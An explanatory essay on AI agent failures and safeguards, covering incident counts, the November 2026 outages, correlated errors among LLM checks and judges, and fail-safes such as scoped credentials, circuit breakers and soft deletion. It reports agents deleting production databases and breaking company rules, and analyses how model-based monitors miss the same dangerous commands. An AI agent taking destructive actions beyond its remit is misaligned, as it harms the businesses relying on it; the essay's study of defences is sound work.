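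Cyera, a data security company, tried to identify the real losses among 7,246 public records. In its article *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) used a language model to filter the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They found 344 relevant cases, including 188 that involved direct harm with no outside attacker. Elsewhere, the article defines the 188 differently, as cases that involved companies' production environments. Its three incident categories add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188.

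Some of the cases are also doubtful. The article lists three runaway loops that each cost $47,000, so it may count one event more than once. It describes some PocketOS data as permanently lost, although Railway had recovered it a month earlier. It also counts robotaxis that stopped in the street, which few people would put in the same category as an agent deleting a database. Deletion is the largest group of damaging incidents in both the article and the Texas A&M catalogue, but both draw on public reports of the same events, so they don't independently confirm each other.

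Publicity also affects incident counts. The number of published incidents is roughly the number of tasks multiplied by the chance of harm per task and the chance that a harmful case becomes public. Wang, Alam and colleagues counted 13 eligible incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but the increase could also come from wider use or more interest from reporters. The published details need checking too. The researchers had to correct 76 of their 253 records, and two conflicted with their sources, including the story of the deleted Swedish television series.

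Many lapses never reach a catalogue. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an agent was using an expired credential. The company took a long time to find the cause because it kept almost no records of what its non-human accounts did. The administrator was responding anonymously to a survey of staff at large American firms by the password company 1Password, so a cataloguer would have no company name or date to record.

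Surveys can reach these unpublished cases, but their results depend heavily on the question. The headline figure in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) comes from a Harris Poll survey for Dataiku, which sells AI management tools. According to *AI-Agent sprawl* (Wprost, 2026), 53% of British chief information officers said an agent had broken company rules and harmed the business or its customers, compared with an average of 31% across eight countries. If the 685 respondents were split equally among the countries, the British figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

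In the same survey, how common rogue agents appear depends on the definition. Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* reports that 80% of officers in the United Arab Emirates had encountered an agent that violated the business's intent, policy or expectations, but only 18% reported any impact. Companies there ran more agents than those in any other surveyed country yet reported the least harm. They may have better controls, or they may be less likely to notice or admit a problem. In Britain, only 49% of firms could reconstruct what the offending agent had done.

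Other security companies' surveys give higher numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that 65% of organisations had an agent-related security incident within a year. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports 95%, but that figure includes other autonomous systems and incidents of any severity. The companies in that survey attributed 28% of their insider incidents to AI or autonomous systems and 43% to careless people.

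Even a perfect survey of this kind wouldn't give a rate per task unless it also recorded how many tasks the agents performed. Suppose 31% of firms had at least one harmful incident, and every task carried the same independent risk. That risk would be about one in 270 if each firm ran 100 tasks, but about one in 27,000 if each ran 10,000.

### Were rogue agents behind the November 2026 outages?

The outages of mid-November 2026 show how easily people can attribute a failure to agents without evidence. Microsoft 365 failed on 12 November, and flight departures stopped across the United States on the 13th. Over the next few days, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency all had problems. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that many people feared rogue agents as well as criminal and state-backed hackers. Some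 people in the US and Britain bought generators and emergency supplies, according to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026).

Microsoft traced its outage to a defect in its gateway servers, not to AI. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that the US aviation authority's old communications equipment had become unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Investigators were examining two sites, including one where a contractor had installed a new router. The authority's head, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", though he hadn't yet established the root cause.

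AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA and bank failures. Models now find software flaws faster than companies can safely fix them, and attackers can use similar models to exploit the flaws that remain. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the failures to botched security patches. If that is right, people caused the outages by changing too much too quickly, and the remedy is better patch testing rather than tighter limits on an agent's permissions.

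The evidence for this explanation is still thin. In *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, Singh reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said only that she suspected patches caused the NSA outage. Someone could have used an agent to write or install a patch, but none of the officials or companies offered evidence of this.

In the L.A. Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), T.J. Marlin, who runs an AI security company, argues that so many failures in one week are too improbable to be a coincidence and probably have something in common. Whether he is right depends on how often such failures normally happen. If major outages occur independently and average two a week, the chance of six or more in a particular week is about 1.7%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 58%. If they average one a week, the yearly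 chance is only about 3%.

Rob Karas of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) compared that week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and said they were "up a little bit" but not significantly, according to MeriTalk (2026). This weakens the case for a common cause. But a count of outages gives a brief local failure the same weight as a nationwide flight stoppage, and Karas acknowledged that the aviation and Microsoft outages were big events.

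Headlines blurred the difference between an agent causing an outage and people causing one while fixing flaws that AI had found. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, blames AI, but the article describes rushed updates. The NSA publicly mentioned only "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance. A catalogue compiled from the headline would therefore include an AI incident that one compiled from the NSA's statement would omit.

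## How much does a second check, a second model or a vote add?

In the Texas A&M tests, checks on agents' tools let through much more harm once the researchers changed the form of the harmful action. How much adding another check helps depends mainly on whether it misses the same dangerous actions as the old one.

Suppose the online shop puts two checks on its agent's commands. Either check can block a command, and each misses 5% of the dangerous ones. If the misses are independent, a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, so 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of dangerous commands get past both, or one in 400. If the checks always miss the same commands, 5% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. Real checks usually fall somewhere in between.

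### What shared causes do to the arithmetic

Nuclear engineers needed a simple way to estimate how often backup equipment would fail along with the equipment it was backing up. In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, in which a fraction *β* of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all the parts at once. The remaining failures are independent. For two checks that each miss a share *p* of dangerous commands, the chance that both miss is roughly

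*βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

If a fifth of the misses are shared, the chance that both checks miss is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.04² = 1.16%, more than four times the independent figure. A third check only reduces it to 1.006%, and adding more would never bring it below 1%, because the shared cause makes every check miss. Halving the shared fraction instead would bring the figure for two checks down to 0.7%.

Shared causes matter even when they are uncommon. With a miss rate of 5%, they produce as many joint misses as coincidence does once they account for about one miss in 22. *β* is hard to know because engineers estimate it from records of past equipment failures, and a company that has just built a check for its agent has no such records.

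Two checks can also fail together even when no single fault affects both. Eckhardt and Lee showed why in a 1985 NASA report, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write the same program and the system uses the majority's output. Even if the programmers never communicate, their programs will tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others.

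Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. For that input, two separately chosen programs both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

The second step uses the definition of variance. The squared mean is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent, and the variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs. Variance is never negative, so in this model two programs fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

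The same applies to the shop's checks. Suppose each check misses half of the trickiest 10% of dangerous commands and catches all the rest. Each check still misses 5% of dangerous commands overall, but 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% get past both, ten times the 0.25% expected if the checks failed independently.

A third check would halve this to 1.25%, because each new check here has an even chance of catching a tricky command. It barely helped in the beta-factor example because Fleming's shared cause makes every check fail. A company that knows only how often two checks fail together can't tell which situation it is in, so it can't predict how much a third would help.

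How the company combines the checks also matters. If it blocks a command only when most checks object, the tricky commands still get through half the time, whether three checks vote or thirty-one, so the overall miss rate stays at 5%. Blocking a command when any check objects reduces misses but creates more false alarms. If each check independently blocks 5% of safe commands by mistake, three together block about 14%.

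### Deliberate diversity and a test of independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every program came from the same pool of programmers, so the same inputs were hard for all of them. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller considered what happens if the developers deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the chance that a program from method A and one from method B both fail is

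E[*θ*<sub>A</sub>]E[*θ*<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to work well where the other fails. Diverse checks can therefore do better than independent ones. Suppose each of the shop's two checks misses half of the dangerous commands in a particular 10% of them and catches all the rest. If that 10% is the same for both checks, both miss 2.5% of dangerous commands. If half of each group overlaps, they both miss 1.25%. If the groups overlap only by chance, they both miss 0.25%, and if the groups don't overlap, at least one check catches every dangerous command.

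The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

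Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Every program failed on less than 1% of the tests. If the failures had been independent, the chance of eight coinciding even once in a million tests would therefore have been below about one in 5,000. The engineer Jack Ganssle quotes the researchers' conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

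Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused critics of misdescribing their work. The study has limits, since it used students, one problem and randomly generated inputs. For this problem, it ruled out estimating the reliability of the whole system by multiplying the programs' failure rates together. It didn't show that redundancy is useless, because a vote among three programs could still have corrected any error that only one of them made.

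Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify this multiplication for very reliable systems. If a system should fail no more than once in a billion hours, testing one machine for that long would take about 114,000 years.

Engineers have also used two programs without relying on a vote. Knight and Leveson mention the Airbus A310, whose wing-flap control system disconnected if two separately written programs disagreed for long enough, and a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both systems responded to disagreement by stopping, so neither had to determine which program was right. A fault that both programs shared would still have gone undetected.

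Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the approach again. Extra model reviewers are cheap too. How much the extra versions or reviewers help depends partly on whether different models make different mistakes.

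### Do different language models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another set of 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the first set, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

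These figures show which wrong answer two models gave when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. A check that can only approve or block can miss a dangerous command only by approving it, so the important measure is how often two checks approve the same dangerous command.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge whether answers from 39 models were correct, without an answer key. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model by how much their mistakes overlapped beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because similar models were often more accurate, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

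In one example, a large Qwen model acting as judge rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model correct 67% of the time, although the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test. A company that has a model review the work of a smaller model from the same family is likely to see some of the same leniency. Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

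The models in both studies are now old, but similar experiments with newer ones have found the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses. Three models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91–93% of one test set. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

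Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. By this formula, these three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to 3.5. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.56, any number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same limit.

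The table below shows how the correlation between two checks' misses would affect their combined performance if each check missed 5% of dangerous commands. The chance that both miss a dangerous command is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each check's miss rate and *ρ* is the correlation.

| Correlation between misses | Example | Both checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent checks | 0.25% |
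| 0.19 | The beta-factor example, with a fifth of misses shared | 1.2% |
| 0.21 | The ten open-weight judges of Hossain and colleagues | 1.2% |
| 0.47 | The example in which 10% of commands are tricky | 2.5% |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 2.9% |
| 1 | Checks that always miss the same commands | 5% |

The rows for real models are only illustrations, because choosing the better response is a different task from spotting a dangerous command. Still, they suggest that a second frontier model may catch less than half of what the first one misses.

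Choosing a second model from a different company may not help much. Error correlation was 0.42 between judges from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Errors were much less correlated between frontier and open-weight models, at 0.07, but the open-weight models were wrong about a third of the time. From the published averages, I would expect a frontier judge and an open-weight one to be wrong together on roughly 4% of items, against 5% for two of the three frontier judges. The mixed pair would disagree on about 35% of items and the frontier pair on about 6%, so the mixed pair would leave far more disputes to settle.

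Asking the same model again is worse still. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on four tasks, including a review of programs into which the researchers had put bugs. When one model voted several times, with some randomness in its output, the typical correlation was close to 1. A majority of three such votes was barely better than one vote. Models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. (Li and Hai measure the correlation between underlying scores that they assume produce the votes, so their figures tend to be higher than those of Hossain and colleagues.)

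### What a vote can still do

Correlated errors limit what a majority vote can achieve. Under Li and Hai's simplest model, if every voter has a 5% error rate and the correlation is 0.6, a vote among an unlimited number of models would still be wrong 1.7% of the time. This improves on a single model, but 1.7% is the best case, and most of the votes would add almost nothing.

A vote can also score lower than its members. On a second test set, the three frontier judges averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%. On the first set, the majority scored 93.3% against an average of 92%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The comparison with the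 best model is a little unfair to the vote, because a company has to know which model is best before it sees the answers.

Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that in an open-ended calculation, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. This doesn't help with a decision to approve or block, where only one answer is wrong. It also doesn't help much when models tend to err in the same direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and 30 estimates from different models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

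The number of votes needed for approval may matter more than who votes. Li and Hai compared simple majorities with thresholds based on the relative harm of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Setting the threshold by harm, while still assuming that reviewers' errors were independent, reduced the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Accounting for correlation as well reduced it only to 50.77. A company that uses several reviewers should therefore first decide how many must approve a destructive command. Requiring unanimous approval is sensible for deleting a live database, though correlated errors weaken this protection.

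### Can voting reduce errors to a few per million?

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, make a much bolder claim for voting. Their system divides a job into small steps, has several cheap models attempt each step and takes the most common answer. They report that 13 votes from models with a 5% error rate produce 3.4 errors per million steps, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma.

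The paper's appendix states that the figures follow from the binomial formula, which gives the chance that most of a group of independent voters are wrong. The headline rate of 3.4 errors per million is therefore a calculation, not a count of errors. It is also wrong as a calculation, because the formula gives about 1 error per million for 13 votes, and 3.4 is the standard the paper was aiming for. Showing by testing that the rate is no higher than 3.4 per million, with 95% confidence, would take about 880,000 steps without an error.

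The more serious problem is independence. Patel and colleagues put the error correlation between different model families at 0.08, much lower than the figures from Li and Hai or for the frontier judges. Like the beta-factor model, their formula for correlated errors assumes that all the models share an outcome with probability *ρ* and otherwise vote independently. With their correlation and a 5% error rate for each model, the shared part alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the rate they claim.

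Solving the paper's formula for 13 votes gives a maximum tolerable correlation of about 0.00005, which no group of language models is likely to meet. The paper puts the maximum at about 0.99 because of an algebra mistake.

Their trials don't fit the independent model well either. If five voters each had an independent 5% chance of error, two or more would be wrong on about 2% of steps, but about 11% of the votes were contested. Some of these may have involved ambiguous tasks, or correct answers the software failed to recognise as equivalent, so the trials don't give a reliable error rate.

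The paper still supports the smaller claim that a vote among cheap models can have a lower error rate than one larger model. With a correlation of 0.08, its formula gives five cheap models an error rate of about 0.5%, half the 1% it reports for the larger model, GPT-4o. With a correlation of 0.18, the paper's figure for samples from one model with added randomness, the formula gives about 1%, no better than GPT-4o. Whether voting is worthwhile therefore depends on the correlation, which a company would have to measure for its own tasks.

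Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that every model shares, so agreement can be weak evidence. They also describe how disagreement can be a useful warning, even if the models aren't independent. In one case, the models split 3–2 on whether a security problem was critical, and the split prompted a human review.

### Can an extra safeguard make things worse?

The extra checks described so far have, at worst, wasted money or raised false alarms. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that redundancy can also reduce safety. He developed the argument in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents involving American nuclear weapons, and in a 2004 article on whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure. He describes three ways this can happen: the extra parts add complexity, people rely on one another to do the work, and they take more risks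 because they feel safer.

Added parts can fail in ways that damage the rest of the system. In 1966, a piece of metal added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety feature came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Microsoft's traffic-management software also caused harm when it moved requests from frozen servers to healthy ones. An agent's second check could cause harm by blocking a command when the agent is halfway through moving live orders, or by leaking a credential that the check needs.

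We can estimate how much harm of this kind would cancel the benefit. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each check misses 5% of the dangerous ones. Over 10,000 commands, one check lets through an average of 0.5 dangerous commands. If the two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.56, adding the second check reduces this average to 0.29. If the second check itself causes an equally bad accident more than about once in 48,000 commands, the shop would be safer without it.

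A second reviewer can also dilute responsibility, since two reviewers who know about each other may both read less carefully. This is as much a problem for the people who set up agents as for those who review the agents' commands. Anthropic and its contractor could each have checked whether the test network was closed, and neither did. If two reviewers' misses were independent, each could miss up to 22% before the pair did worse than one careful reviewer who misses 5%. At a correlation of 0.56, the limit is only 8.4%, so a modest loss of care would make the pair worse than the single careful reviewer.

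A developer who trusts the checks might also take more risks, such as giving the agent wider access or no longer reading its plans. Independent checks would still leave the shop better off unless this made dangerous commands 20 times as common. With a correlation of 0.56, an increase of about 70% would wipe out the gain.

Knight and Leveson report that some supporters of N-version programming thought voting would allow each program to be less reliable, and that one suggestion was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. Patel and colleagues recommend cheap models with a 5% error rate because they expect voting to remove the errors. Using less reliable components may save money, but it relies on voting to provide a safety margin before anyone has shown that the margin exists.

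Sagan's argument shows that redundancy can backfire, but not that it usually does. PocketOS, for example, got its data back because Railway had an extra copy at another site that the agent's token couldn't destroy. Sagan's argument is strongest against adding more of the same protection, because the benefit is small and even a minor side effect can outweigh it.

### Checks of different kinds

The best reply to Sagan is to choose checks with different weaknesses, following Littlewood and Miller's model. The shop could use a fixed rule, a language model and a test of the resulting data.

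| Check | How it works | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Blocks deletions outside the test database | Harm through a command the rule doesn't recognise |
| Language model | Judges whether the command fits the developer's request | Misleading or ambiguous text that also misled the agent |
| Test of the resulting state | Runs the command on a copy and counts the orders before and after | Damage to anything the test doesn't measure |

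A persuasive but false explanation might fool the model, but not a rule that ignores explanations. If an unusual deletion command got past the rule, the test would still detect that the orders were gone. Goel and colleagues similarly argue that safety measures inside models add more when their benefits are uncorrelated.

Different kinds of check can still share a cause of failure. Suppose the rule, the model and the state test all read the settings file that wrongly lists the live database as the test one. The rule would allow the deletion, the model would classify the deletion as matching the request, and the state test might treat the loss of "test" orders as harmless. To avoid this, at least one check should get the database's identity from somewhere else, such as the hosting company. The agent's credential also should not allow it to switch off the checks.

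None of the model comparisons above measured how often a rule, a model and a state test miss the same dangerous command, so there is good reason to expect that combining them helps, but the size of the benefit is unknown. A company can measure it by running a set of dangerous commands in a safe copy of its own system and counting how many get past both checks. With 200 such commands and two checks that each miss 5%, you would expect about 0.5 joint misses if the misses were independent and about six if their correlation were 0.56. The set would have to include unusual commands, because almost any pair of checks would look good on easy cases alone.

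## Which fail-safes limit the damage of a wrong action?

Even with several good checks, some wrong actions will get through. The damage then depends on what the agent's credential permits, how much it can do before something stops it, and whether anyone can reverse the result.

### Before the action: credentials, copies and limits

A company can issue a credential that covers only the current task and expires soon afterwards. The token at PocketOS had neither limit. Railway now lets users connect an agent by logging in through a browser and choosing which workspaces and projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab explains that the tokens for this connection are short-lived and that the user keeps none on disk, so an agent searching files wouldn't find one.

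The main drawback is effort, because somebody has to work out what each task needs. A long task may also lose its access halfway through. Expiry doesn't prevent a mistake made while the token is valid, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds. The connection offers only predefined tools, but a predefined tool can still act on the wrong project if the user has allowed access to that project. The connection also can't restrict an agent that has found an older token elsewhere. Abdelwahab's claim that predefined tools mean "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong.

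Separate test and live environments limit which data a mistake can reach, as long as the credentials are separate too. Railway lets administrators mark an environment as restricted, so other team members can see that it exists but can't read its variables, the settings that often hold passwords and database addresses. They can still publish code to it through git, and that code might include a command that deletes a table. Test copies also cost money to run and become less like the live system over time, so a change that works on 50 invented orders may stall on five million real ones.

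Staging holds a change back until someone has seen what it would do. On Railway, edits collect in a list, and the user can review the difference between the current and proposed settings (a "diff"), discard individual edits and deploy the rest. A database deletion would appear there as a removed item. The review takes time, and a hurried reviewer may miss something. Staging also works only for changes that go through it. The agent at PocketOS called the API directly, so its deletion never appeared in a list. Railway's Guardrails feature lets administrators switch off certain actions for other members of a workspace, but when Abdelwahab wrote, it covered only two ways of exposing a service to the public internet and would not have stopped a deletion.

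Limiting the amount and rate of an agent's transactions caps the loss even if nobody recognises the mistake. Suppose the online shop lets its agent refund up to £50 at a time and 20 times an hour. If the agent starts issuing wrong refunds at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 6 a.m. on Monday, it could pay out £60,000. A further limit of £500 a day would reduce that to at most £2,000, because the 60 hours fall across four calendar days. However, the agent may then have to refuse valid refunds on a busy day.

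A limit on the number of requests can't stop a mistake that takes only one request. Deleting a volume is a single request whether the volume holds ten records or ten million, so a limit on deletions should count the records that would be deleted. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a clean-up command that stayed inside the folder the agent was allowed to use but would have deleted many files. Their software ran the command on a staged copy, found that the number of deletions exceeded a limit, and discarded all the deletions.

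### Why an instruction is not a limit

These limits work only if software enforces them, not if they are merely written in the prompt. A service that enforces a limit checks each request against the rule and rejects any that break it, whatever led the agent to send them. An instruction in the prompt only influences which action the model generates next, so it can make some actions less likely but can't make any impossible.

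Even a very effective instruction will probably fail eventually. If a model has an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule each time it could, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 500 such occasions is over 99%.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on simulated office tasks, such as billing customers and announcing software releases, while making some of their requests fail. Each task ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, the share of runs with a duplicated action rose from 12% to 22% in cases where checking would have shown the agent what had happened. But when the network delivered a request twice without showing an error, the sentence made little difference (74% with it and 75% without it) because the agents never learned that anything was wrong.

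A limit can also be set wrongly, even if it is enforced. Railway's software correctly enforced the scope of PocketOS's token, but that scope was far too broad.

### During the action: time-outs, retries and circuit breakers

A time-out sets how long the harness waits for a service before giving up. If it is too short, the harness abandons requests that would have succeeded, and if it is too long, the agent sits idle. After a time-out, the harness can retry with a delay that doubles each time, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Engineers usually add a random amount, known as jitter, to each delay so that hundreds of agents whose requests failed together don't all retry at once.

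If the service stays down, a circuit breaker can stop the retries. It has three states, named after an electrical circuit:

- **Closed:** requests pass through, and the software counts failures.
- **Open:** the software rejects every request immediately, without contacting the service.
- **Half-open:** after a pause, the software lets a test request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes; if it fails, the breaker opens again.

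AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* gives example settings for a circuit breaker. The breaker opens when half of the requests in a 60-second window fail, or after five time-outs in a row, and tests the service again after 30 seconds.

Suppose the shop's software sends one request a second to a payment service, with a ten-second time-out, and the service goes down for ten minutes. Without a breaker, the shop sends 600 requests. With the rule of five time-outs, the breaker opens after 14 seconds, when the shop has sent about 15. It then sends a test request every 40 seconds (the 30-second pause plus the ten-second time-out), which adds 14 more before the service recovers, for a total of 29. However, the breaker may keep blocking requests for up to about 40 seconds after the service recovers.

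Agents that use the same service should share a circuit breaker. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends keeping the breaker's state where every agent can read it. If 50 agents each had a separate breaker that tripped after five time-outs, it would take 250 time-outs for all of them to stop calling the service.

A circuit breaker that counts errors won't trip when a wrong action succeeds. Railway's API accepted the PocketOS deletion as a valid request, so there was no error to count. To limit this kind of damage, the breaker has to count deletions or money paid, and once tripped, it should stay open until someone has investigated the cause.

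A breaker can also interrupt a task halfway. AWS recommends planning a fallback for each tool, such as an alternative tool, a reduced service or a handover to a person, and telling users when quality has dropped. But if a payment company timed out after taking the money, sending the payment through a second company would charge the customer twice, and neither company would see a duplicate. Because measures that work separately can fail in combination like this, AWS also recommends injecting faults into a test system every quarter.

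Waiting longer before each retry reduces the load on a service but doesn't make a retry safe. Li tested harness software that automatically retried time-outs and server errors up to three times with growing delays, a common default. These retries cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Automatic retries caused no such drop when they were limited to requests the service had clearly rejected.

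### After the action: soft deletion at Railway

Railway's *Changelog #0288*, from 1 May 2026, confirmed that the 48-hour soft deletion of volumes now applied on every route. It works the same way whether a person, a script or an agent sent the request, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the mistake. The owner has to keep unwanted data for two more days, but this is usually a minor drawback. The main weakness is the deadline, because if an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. Friday, the loss becomes permanent at 5 p.m. Sunday, possibly before anyone is back at work. Soft deletion also doesn't cover a command that empties the database but leaves the volume in place, which is how docrocket-mad lost a business's records. Abdelwahab's assurance that the problem can't happen again is therefore true only of deleted volumes.

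Soft deletion can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a report from August 2026, Railway customer meirelon described moving a database to another region and deleting the old service, which left an unused volume behind. Railway's command-line tool reported that it had deleted the volume, but the volume still appeared in the list. meirelon assumed the deletion had failed and tried the API, then tried attaching the volume to new services and deleting either the volume or the services. After the fifth attempt, meirelon reported a bug. According to Railway's automated reply, the deletion had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour retention period.

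This did no harm, because nobody wanted the volume. But deleting whole services is a riskier way to get rid of a volume than the original command, and an agent that misread the same message might go further. The immediate response, which keeps existing scripts working, also hid the delay. meirelon suggested the wording "queued for deletion — retained for 48h". The volume no longer belonged to a service, so it didn't appear on the dashboard, and an owner who wanted to cancel the deletion would have had to find a link in an email.

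### Backups that the agent cannot delete

Soft deletion gives the owner hours or days to notice a mistake, while a backup can give months. But the backup helps only if the mistake that destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. Backups are safest in a different account, under a credential that the agent's harness never holds. The program that makes the backups should be able to add copies but not delete old ones. Railway's delay on deleting backups gives the owner more time but is weaker protection than keeping them where the token can't delete them.

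Restoring a backup loses whatever has happened since the last copy. A shop that backs up nightly would lose up to 24 hours of orders, or 12 on average. Mistakes that go unnoticed are harder to repair. If an agent enters wrong prices, nobody notices for 40 days, and the shop keeps only the last 30 nightly backups, all of them will contain the wrong prices.

### Checkpoints and compensating actions

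A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state, such as its conversation, its plan and sometimes its working files. If a run goes wrong, the harness restores the checkpoint and the agent continues from there. This is quick, but it works only if the checkpoint includes everything that changed. In 15 trials, Chen and colleagues let an agent's step go wrong and then tried to undo it. Git's reset command typically left 73 differences behind because it ignores untracked files. Adding git's clean-up command allowed work to resume in 12 trials, but git still failed to restore some file permissions. The researchers' own system, which discards a staged copy, took about four milliseconds and succeeded in all 15.

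Restoring a checkpoint can't undo an action in somebody else's system, so the company needs compensating actions, such as cancelling a booking. A sequence of steps that each have a compensating action is called a saga, a term from a 1987 paper on databases. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If a booking fails, the software cancels the earlier ones in reverse order. The airline gives a full refund, but the hotel charges a fee, and nobody can unsend the email.

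Services rarely supply the information needed to plan how to undo an action. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a developer label a tool as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these labels don't specify which action would reverse the tool's effect, who may perform it, what it would cost or how long it remains possible.

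Compensation is also harder when several agents work at once, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns. If one agent raises a price and another sends invoices at the new price, restoring the old price leaves the invoices wrong. Researchers have given reversal little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

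### One payment, sent twice

Restoring a checkpoint can itself cause damage if an action has already succeeded. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens, using the example of a $500 payment to Bob. The reference numbers below are invented.

1. The harness saves a checkpoint.
2. The model writes a payment request with a new reference number, A17. The bank has no record of A17, so it pays Bob $500 and stores the number.
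3. A malformed receipt crashes the agent.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint. Nothing in the agent's restored state mentions the payment.
5. The model writes the request again with a new number, B52. The bank has no record of B52, so it pays Bob another $500.

The reference number is an idempotency key. It would have prevented the second payment if the agent had sent A17 again, but the restored model wrote a new number. Even with deliberate randomness turned off, rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output.

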